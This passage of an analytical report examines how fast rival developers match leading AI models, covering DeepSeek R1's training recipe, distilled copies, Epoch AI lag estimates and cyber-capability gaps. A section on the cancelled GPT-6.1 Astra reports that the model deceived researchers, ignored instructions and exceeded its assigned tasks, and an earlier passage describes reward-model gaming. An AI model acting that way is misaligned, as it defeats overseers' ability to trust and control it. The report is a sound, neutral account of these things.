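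The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total covers only these final runs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the base model at about $6 million more, so the reasoning stage added roughly 5%. The total also leaves out salaries, the chips DeepSeek owned, a trial on a 30-billion-weight model that gave the team the confidence to scale up, and several failures. One failure was a version of the tree search that outsiders had guessed was behind Q*. DeepSeek's researchers tried it, inspired by AlphaGo, but found that written text offers far more possible continuations at each point than a board game does. They also tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, but could not reliably define a step or tell whether one was correct. DeepSeek reported both failures, which saved its readers some of the expense of repeating them.

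The runs took less than twelve days in total, which matters more for a rival's timetable than their price. A developer with an equally good base model, the questions and the software could therefore repeat the reinforcement learning in two weeks. Unless R1-Lite needed far more compute than its successor, most of the two months between o1-preview and R1-Lite must have gone on something other than the final training run. DeepSeek could have spent that time on engineering, collecting questions, or work it had begun before September.

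Interconnects found the January report thin on those matters. The report described the rewards and the order of the stages but gave few details of the data and none of the infrastructure. The peer-reviewed version filled some of the gaps. It listed about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles among the reinforcement-learning data, and outlined software that splits the work into four modules. Despite the gaps in the first report, the newsletter concluded in January that technical recipes are not normally "moats", because a proof of concept or a leak usually gets the knowledge out. It pointed to lower prices as the immediate consequence. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the same number from R1.

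### What smaller copies reproduced

Within days of R1's release, the AI company Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the parts of the recipe that DeepSeek had not published. By 4 February, according to *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025), the project had a working version of the GRPO algorithm, and outsiders were already applying it to other models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher, said they could teach a model like Meta's Llama to do mathematics "almost from scratch". He gave no scores, and the project was still assembling its datasets, so at that point Open-R1 had shown that the algorithm was easy to reimplement but not that anyone could rebuild R1.

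In DeepSeek's own experiments with smaller models, imitating R1 worked better than reinforcement learning. The team ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and the resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME. A model from the same family, trained to imitate R1's 800,000 examples with no reinforcement learning, solved 72.6% and also did better on every other test in the comparison. Even a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 28.9% by imitation, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%.

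Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), at Stanford and other institutions, took imitation much further in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, solve them. They threw out badly formatted questions and any that two ordinary Qwen models could already answer. They chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496, spread over 50 subjects and weighted towards questions with long solutions. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed for its own, slightly different chips. The $14 excludes the cost of the base model and of Google's answers.

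| Model | Method | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | starting model for s1 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1-32B | imitation, 1,000 examples | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation, 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
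| o1 | undisclosed | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

s1's headline result was beating o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. That is a relative gain, equal to twelve percentage points on a 30-problem exam. Part of the score came from a trick used while the model was answering. When the model tried to stop thinking, the software removed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led it to find its own mistake. This helped it solve 17 problems instead of 15. The benefit ran out after about six interruptions, and the model could start repeating itself.

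The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues got substantially worse results when they picked 1,000 examples at random, and hardly any improvement when they used all 59,000. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, according to the model that graded them, so the student probably learned a way of working more than a set of facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the same model, agrees with DeepSeek's researchers that the ability to reason is already latent in pretrained weights.

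s1 is cheap because someone else had already paid for the expensive part. Its teacher, Gemini, solved 60.0% of the AIME when the group tested it, and s1 got close to that level without passing it. The project shows that a firm with access to a rival's written reasoning can acquire much of the behavior in an afternoon. It says little about whether that firm could have produced the first such model. A later version, s1.1, switched to solutions written by R1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, so a published model from China had become the teacher for an American university project.

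The copies therefore reproduced the effect without fully matching o1. All those with 32 billion weights wrote long solutions and made large gains in mathematics, where the best came within two points of the o1 that OpenAI announced in September 2024. The same copy was 15 points behind on GPQA, which requires extensive scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. Imitation seems to transfer a method of reasoning more easily than the knowledge needed to apply it.

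The success of imitation also raises the question of whether DeepSeek imitated o1. The company told the Nature referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Tunstall, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be 100% sure of this, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested the recipe was good enough without such examples.

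Another of DeepSeek's small experiments may help date its discovery of the method. The team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, for about 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The paper places this work "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model", but the phrase could refer to either DeepSeek's experiment or Alibaba's release. The team says it wanted a base model that could not have seen o1-style reasoning, which requires only that the release came before o1. If the experiment did too, DeepSeek already had the central result when OpenAI announced o1.

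### Why the base model had to be strong

The same algorithm improved V3-Base far more than the small models, and the formula partly explains why. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they get the same reward, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from the question. "There is no learning signal whatsoever," Kambhampati told Science News. He described the base model as a guesser that must already have the right answer among its most likely attempts. Training then makes that answer the most likely one.

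The developer needs questions that its model can sometimes solve, because a group of 16 attempts that all fail or all succeed is uninformative. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time, V3-Base's starting average on the AIME, fails all 16 attempts about 7% of the time. A model that solves it 1% of the time fails all 16 about 85% of the time, which wastes most of the compute used on that question. A better base model therefore makes a much larger and harder set of questions usable.

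DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, gave no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves instead of checking their work. Substantial gains came only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. The result on Qwen2-Math-7B does not fit this pattern neatly, since that model was also small yet finished 14 points ahead of the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. It may have been a better starting point because Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics, but the researchers do not explain the difference.

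V3-Base may also have gained from answers written by OpenAI models in its web data. Science News also noted that supervised training on human-written material had shaped the model before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce R1's ability, and a rival that copied only this stage would have lacked most of what made it work.

### Extending the recipe in 2025 and 2026

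Other developers soon modified the algorithm. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which skips any question whose answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO also drops the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, so that the model can explore more freely. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correct answers, because rewards for tidy formatting can limit exploration. *AgentMath* (2025) trains a mathematics model that can use tools, which R1 could not. It also drops the penalty, and it adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical.

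DeepSeek had done little on software engineering because running tests on real programs is slow enough to delay training. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, the SWE-RL project avoided this delay by comparing the model's fix with the one programmers had adopted, and its model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs. By 2025 the Korean company LG was combining chat and long reasoning in a single model, EXAONE 4.0, trained with reinforcement learning and practice on long tasks involving tools.

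The recipe could have used much more compute. Interconnects reported that R1-Zero's scores still seemed to be rising when DeepSeek ended the run, which had already lasted thousands of steps, compared with the hundreds its author's own team normally used. DeepSeek's researchers expected further progress to require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's researchers were less confident about tasks that a program cannot grade. When they trained a model for too long against a reward model that scored helpfulness, its reward kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse. They therefore used such reward models only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage. They had no reliable way to reward better answers in essays and other open-ended writing, so they relied mainly on examples that people had annotated.

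## How long do rivals take to match a model after its release?

DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on the 2024 AIME, so DeepSeek caught up on that exam about a month after OpenAI put o1 on sale. R1 trails o1 on the ECI, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1 has 142.7 points and R1 has 139.7. DeepSeek did not release a model that scored as high as o1 until V3.2-Exp in late September 2025, more than nine months after o1. The measured lag therefore depends on the test, the definition of a match, and the rival.

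### Computing a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a model's score and find the first later release from another developer that scores at least as high. The method also works in reverse, by starting with a follower and finding the earliest older model with an equal score.

OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 126.2, on 14 March 2023. The first rival to match it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scores 126.5 and came out 11.6 months later, on 29 February 2024. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it 3.4 months later, on 31 March 2025. GPT-5, which scores 150, came out on 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November, also after 3.4 months.

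Small disagreements over dates don't change these figures much. A separate Epoch AI page gives 98 days between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 104, which shortens the lag to 3.2 months.

The rule for what counts as a match can matter far more. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.06. xAI's Grok 4 came out 2.8 months later and scores 146.91. Under a strict rule, Grok 4 failed to match o3, and the first rival to do so was Gemini 3 Pro, after 7.1 months. But the uncertainty ranges for Grok 4 and o3 are almost identical, and most people would call the two models equal. The strict rule therefore more than doubles the lag because of a 0.15-point difference that means nothing by itself.

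The table below shows the first follower of each kind to match each of seven record-setting OpenAI models, with the lag in months. It uses the strict rule and Epoch AI's September scores, which cover releases up to 13 August 2026.

| OpenAI model | Released | First closed rival | First open-weight model | First Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 11.6 | Llama 3.1-405B, 16.3 | Qwen2.5-72B, 18.2 |
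| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.4 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 7.2 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 7.1 | Kimi K2.5, 9.4 | Kimi K2.5, 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.4 | GLM-5.1, 8.0 | GLM-5.1, 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, 4.1 | Kimi K3, 7.1 | Kimi K3, 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 3.2 | none yet | none yet |
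| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1.5 | none yet | none yet |

### Closed rivals

The first rivals to match a new model are usually companies that, like OpenAI, keep their weights private. Since o1, the fastest of them has typically taken three to four months. No later model has gone unmatched for almost a year, as GPT-4 did.

Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top spot on the index after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and found that they typically held it for about seven weeks. A company can overtake its own model, so this figure doesn't measure how long rivals take to catch up. In the September scores, which also have 17 changes at the top, only nine moved the lead to a different company, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI had the leading model on 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead.

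A model may hold the record only briefly because rivals are close behind or because its own developer releases often. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI set four records in a row. Anthropic matched the first, set by GPT-5.2 Pro, in April, but OpenAI had moved further ahead by then. A firm can stay in first place for months while rivals keep matching models it released a few months earlier.

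The time until the first rival catches up is also a poor guide to how long the others take. The next table lists the months from o1's release until each developer had its own model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | First model to match o1 | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 5.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
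| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | 9.4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 10.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 12.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 15.7 |
| Mistral | none by 13 August 2026 | more than 19 |

The fastest company took a little over three months to match o1's score, and the median of the nine took more than nine months. Some of these dates may be too late, because the index leaves out models without enough benchmark results, and Mistral's best model missed o1's score by less than 0.2 points. Even so, a developer's lead over the whole field ends when the first rival matches its model, while its lead over a particular company can last several times as long.

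DeepSeek was among the first to release a reasoning model, but it was fifth to match o1 on the index, a lower place than the first months of 2025 suggested. The index is broad, so it reflects R1's weaker factual knowledge, which the mathematics scores did not show. DeepSeek had the technique early but needed longer to get the full capability.

### Open-weight models

Since o1, the first open-weight model to match a leading model has arrived seven to nine months after it. Epoch AI estimates a shorter average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, but its figure measures something different.

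For each day in the period, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better than the best open-weight model available that day. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026 with a score of 150.9, was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But the best closed models had stayed at about GPT-5's level until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so the lag by this measure was 4.6 months.

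The lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, then drops. By strict scores, it was 5.7 months when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January, reached 8 months by early April, and fell to 4.6 months when GLM-5.1 came out. Measuring only on release days would therefore understate the average lag.

Epoch AI also used a more generous standard for catching up. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated all the scores each time, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

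Open models trailed by eight points on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Together, these figures give a rough lag of almost seven months, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the headline one.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, estimated that open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap had sometimes vanished. Before o1-mini came out in September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rise to four months in the 2026 analysis is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because four months is well within the earlier range and the two analyses used different methods. The earlier one averaged the lag over levels of capability, and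 the later one averaged it over days.

The formula that connects release dates to the true lead uses the time from one release to another. By that measure, an open-weight developer took about eight months to match GPT-5, and a closed company had offered GPT-5's level of capability throughout that period.

Models that can run on a home computer take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an August 2025 study as finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

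### Chinese developers

Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so the figures for Chinese models and open-weight models are similar, but the two groups are not identical. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was American, and China's first came about two months later. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed.

Epoch AI estimated that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For each day, it again measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, this time treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap is the time from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

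That maximum is sensitive to small changes in the scores. Epoch AI has since recalculated them, and DeepSeek-V2 is now 1.6 points below GPT-4, outside the one-point margin. Under the same rule, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 would now be Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, almost 15 months after GPT-4. If a match had to score at least as high as GPT-4, the first would be Qwen2.5-72B, after 18 months.

No Chinese model had passed o3 by the end of 2025, but Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026, and later models have kept the gap towards the lower end of the old range. By the one-point rule, Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind the American frontier on its release day, GLM-5.1 was 4.6 months behind, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was 5.2, and Kimi K3, released in July, was 4.4. The average lag over all days must be higher than on release days. There is no sign in these figures that the Chinese lag was growing in the first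 half of 2026.

Moonshot started offering Kimi K3 on 16 July but said it would not release the weights until the end of the month, so the model's lag as an open-weight release was about two weeks longer.

### Hacking skills

Governments care about how far open models lag closed ones in hacking skills because a closed developer can monitor its customers and block misuse, while nobody can recall public weights. Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to catch up.

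The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months in tests of models from January to September 2025.

The two ends of the estimate come from different tests. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. The longer test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude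 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

AISI puts less weight on the network attack because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. Rivals might catch up on these two abilities at different speeds.

The followers were also cheaper to run, with a full run of the network attack costing about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can afford many attempts might care more about price than about a few months' difference in capability.

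AISI warned that its result does not predict how quickly open models will reproduce the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reached the compatible conclusion that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

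The latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, is a little longer. On a version of the index made up of hacking tests, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the comparison cannot show whether the gap widened after July.

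Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, in hours of human work, and estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The Decoder reported that the group also found this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

A model's lag in months doesn't show defenders whether it can already do harm. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was months behind the frontier, had built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

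### The precedent of GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier used case studies to trace when other developers built models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, and how they obtained the knowledge and resources to do so.

Seven months after GPT-3's release, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first explicit replication took 23 months. Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, copied GPT-3's size and general design.

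DeepMind took seven months to match GPT-3 and Meta took 23, partly because they had different aims. DeepMind was building its own model and had no reason to copy GPT-3 exactly, while Meta wanted a comparable model that it could share with researchers. The time until a faithful copy appears is therefore a poor guide to how long a lead lasts, since the strongest rivals may never make one.

Cottier's seven months end when DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, not when it published the model a year later. The gap between publication dates is about 18 months. Cottier could use the earlier date only because DeepMind later disclosed it.

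Rivals took longer to release models that matched GPT-3 and GPT-4 than they have for any leading model since o1. This may not be only because rivals have become faster, since there were fewer of them in 2020 and large budgets for language models were still unusual.

### How far to trust the numbers

The largest doubt about the four-month estimate for open-weight models is whether public benchmarks overstate their abilities. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than their public results suggest. A plausible reason is that their developers tune them harder for the public tests, in which case the estimate is too short. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that Epoch AI built from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. That result hints at tuning, but some of the difference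 could instead come from a specific weakness with images.

The index also misses some of the strongest closed models. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public results exist, and companies sometimes hold their best systems back. Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump in hacking skills, had no score in the tables from the summer of 2026. Leaving out such a model lowers the measured frontier, which makes every follower look closer to it than they are.

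The scores of old models change, too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the index now includes seven more benchmarks, and each such change leads to new estimates. Epoch AI keeps GPT-5's score at 150, but the scores of other models move relative to it. Epoch AI put the gap between o3 and GPT-5 at about seven points in October 2025, but it is less than three in the September 2026 scores. A lag calculated in 2025 may therefore come out differently today, even for the same models.

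Such revisions can change which model is in the lead. On a summer 2026 page, Epoch AI named GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader, although the data already included Claude Fable 5. In the September scores Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8 points, so the first table lists it as catching GPT-5.5 Pro in 1.5 months. That figure is the least certain in the table because the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

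Poor testing conditions have the opposite effect, making open-weight models look worse than they are. Anyone can host such a model, and some hosts store the weights at lower precision to save money, or configure the software badly. Some results in Epoch AI's data come from models on outside hosts such as Together and Fireworks. AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best performance from each model, so it thinks it slightly underestimated the open ones.

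The measured gap between rival models may depend heavily on how much compute the tester allows. In the Lyptus study, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, that difference equals about ten months of progress, nearly twice the lag between open and closed models. A comparison is fair only if both models have the same budget, and even then the result may hold only for budgets of that size.

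## Do rivals catch up while a capability is still unreleased?

Rivals keep working while a developer has an unreleased model, and one of them could catch up without anyone outside either company knowing. Outsiders can check this only if a developer later publishes its internal dates or journalists obtain them. They have at least some of these dates for four models.

| Model | In-house since | Made known | General release | First rival known to match it |
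|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first internal use) | 7 April 2026 | none | GPT-5.5, April 2026, on one hacking test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 or earlier | late September 2026 | cancelled | no basis for comparison |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | early September 2026 or earlier | 8 September 2026 | still unreleased in October 2026 | perhaps Claude, 20 November 2026, on other problems |

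### GPT-4's seven months

Buck estimates that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after pretraining. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* notes that the company said it spent six months before the release on safety research, risk assessment and further changes. So work on the model took up most of that time.

No rival is known to have come close in those seven months. On the ECI, the first model to match GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released on 4 March 2024, 11.7 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI's data dates the release four days earlier, which gives a lag of 11.6 months. Measured from the end of each model's pretraining, the true lead was 11.7 + 7 − w = 18.7 − w months, where w is the time between the end of Claude 3 Opus's pretraining and its release. Anthropic could have matched GPT-4 before GPT-4 was released only if w was more than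 11.7 months, which is longer than even the ten months sometimes claimed for o1. Another company might have had an equal model and never released it, but it is hard to see why it would have left the market to OpenAI for almost a year.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that its staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done with an earlier model. It published the card, with the model's test results, on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

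Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required these restrictions. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos Preview the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer at first kept from the public entirely.

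AISI's tests help show when a rival first matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed it in 3 of 10. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, so customers could buy a model with the same score at most 23 days after Anthropic published Mythos Preview's card, and at most 65 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos.

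Those 65 days are an upper limit on Anthropic's lead on this test, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 in-house before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study since revised to cover newer models, says that OpenAI appears to have used it internally before release. If OpenAI did so for a month, Anthropic's lead was about five weeks. If OpenAI had the finished model for more than 65 days before release, it was first. Anthropic's lead could also have been shorter because the early version from February may have been weaker than the one AISI tested.

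By May, Anthropic may have been ahead again. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, though, two equally able models with nine successes between them would produce a split at least this favourable to Mythos nearly one time in five. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that Anthropic had moved ahead. The newer Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. AISI observed that later versions of the same model can change AISI's view of the frontier, so a developer can extend its lead without releasing or announcing anything new.

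OpenAI cannot have learned much from Anthropic's card, because 23 days was too short to train, test and release a new model. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months. GPT-5.5 must have been far along in development before outsiders knew what Mythos could do. With o1, by contrast, rivals released their first reasoning models two months after OpenAI showed that the method worked.

AI Frontiers suggests using the gap between internal and public availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms find and fix flaws before attackers get equally capable tools. The restriction gave Anthropic's partners at most 23 days before GPT-5.5 was also on sale. Attackers may have had to wait longer, since OpenAI could monitor its customers and block misuse, and the best open-weight models were still months behind on hacking tests.

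Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, but the ECI cannot show whether it equalled Mythos Preview, which has no score.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped the plan after the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. According to the report, OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on work without human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had not met safety standards.

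According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after those reports. OpenAI claimed that it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. Those claims compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they do not show whether GPT-6.2 can do everything that GPT-6.1 could.

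No one outside OpenAI can tell whether a rival has matched GPT-6.1, because reports of what went wrong in testing can't replace scores. Charnock and colleagues say the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. They distinguish these from models that a developer deploys internally for privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining its own infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. It is less clear how much OpenAI could use GPT-6.1. A model that exceeds its instructions is risky to run on a company's own code, so OpenAI's private advantage may have been smaller than the model's raw ability suggests.

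### Mathematics from an unreleased model

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which model the flow of liquids and gases. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's proof covers a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that the work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours.

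Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the results form 372 families. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI removed three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof, though not whether the result is new or important.

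A month before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also had an unreleased model that could do original mathematics. In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, the company reported that a research version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It failed, but it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of a particular function behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. One result is not enough to tell which company's model was stronger.

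On the day of OpenAI's September announcement, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published their own results on how a smooth outside force can make some fluid equations break down. This is only weak evidence about Anthropic's models, since Alpöge did the work in a personal capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Their work and OpenAI's may not have been fully separate either. Buckmaster and an OpenAI researcher later argued in public about the authorship of the work, which suggests that the two sides had been in touch beforehand.

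The closest thing to a rival result came on 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement. Alpöge posted a note claiming that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with the Lean files. He and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force, the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's proof had not covered. Alpöge had the Riemann proof before he posted it. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive the previous Sunday to ask about making his findings public.

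The Riemann proof looks sound so far, but checking has not finished. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Bloomberg that he had run the check on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful runs by professional mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%. Someone must also confirm that the statement in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported doing this for either proof, and that the fluid paper relied on an unreleased numerical certificate.

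Even if both proofs are correct, they do not show that Anthropic has matched OpenAI's model. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he already understood, and Claude supplied crucial steps near the end. OpenAI says that almost all of its October results came from one agent, usually with a single prompt. A model could be good at solving a very hard problem with an expert's guidance but poor at solving a broad set of problems with little guidance, or the reverse. No rival appears to have published a collection comparable to OpenAI's by late November.

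It also matters which Claude model did the work. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement left this out. If the model was already on sale, Anthropic's public product could contribute to a result as celebrated as the one OpenAI had achieved with a private model. If it was an internal version, both companies were holding back strong mathematical models at the same time, and release dates would not show which was ahead.

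Smaller companies may be able to compete on particular problems. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* reported in October that the Israeli company doubleAI had spent less than $2,000 to improve a constant in a graph-theory problem that had been open for 38 years. The article said the problem had challenged OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, but the claim came from doubleAI's founder on social media.

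### The value of inside information

Buck estimates that a job at a frontier AI company, with the private information that comes with it, would be as useful to him in helping AI go well as knowing today everything he would know 2.5 months from now. His estimate is similar to the median guess of the company staff he asked.

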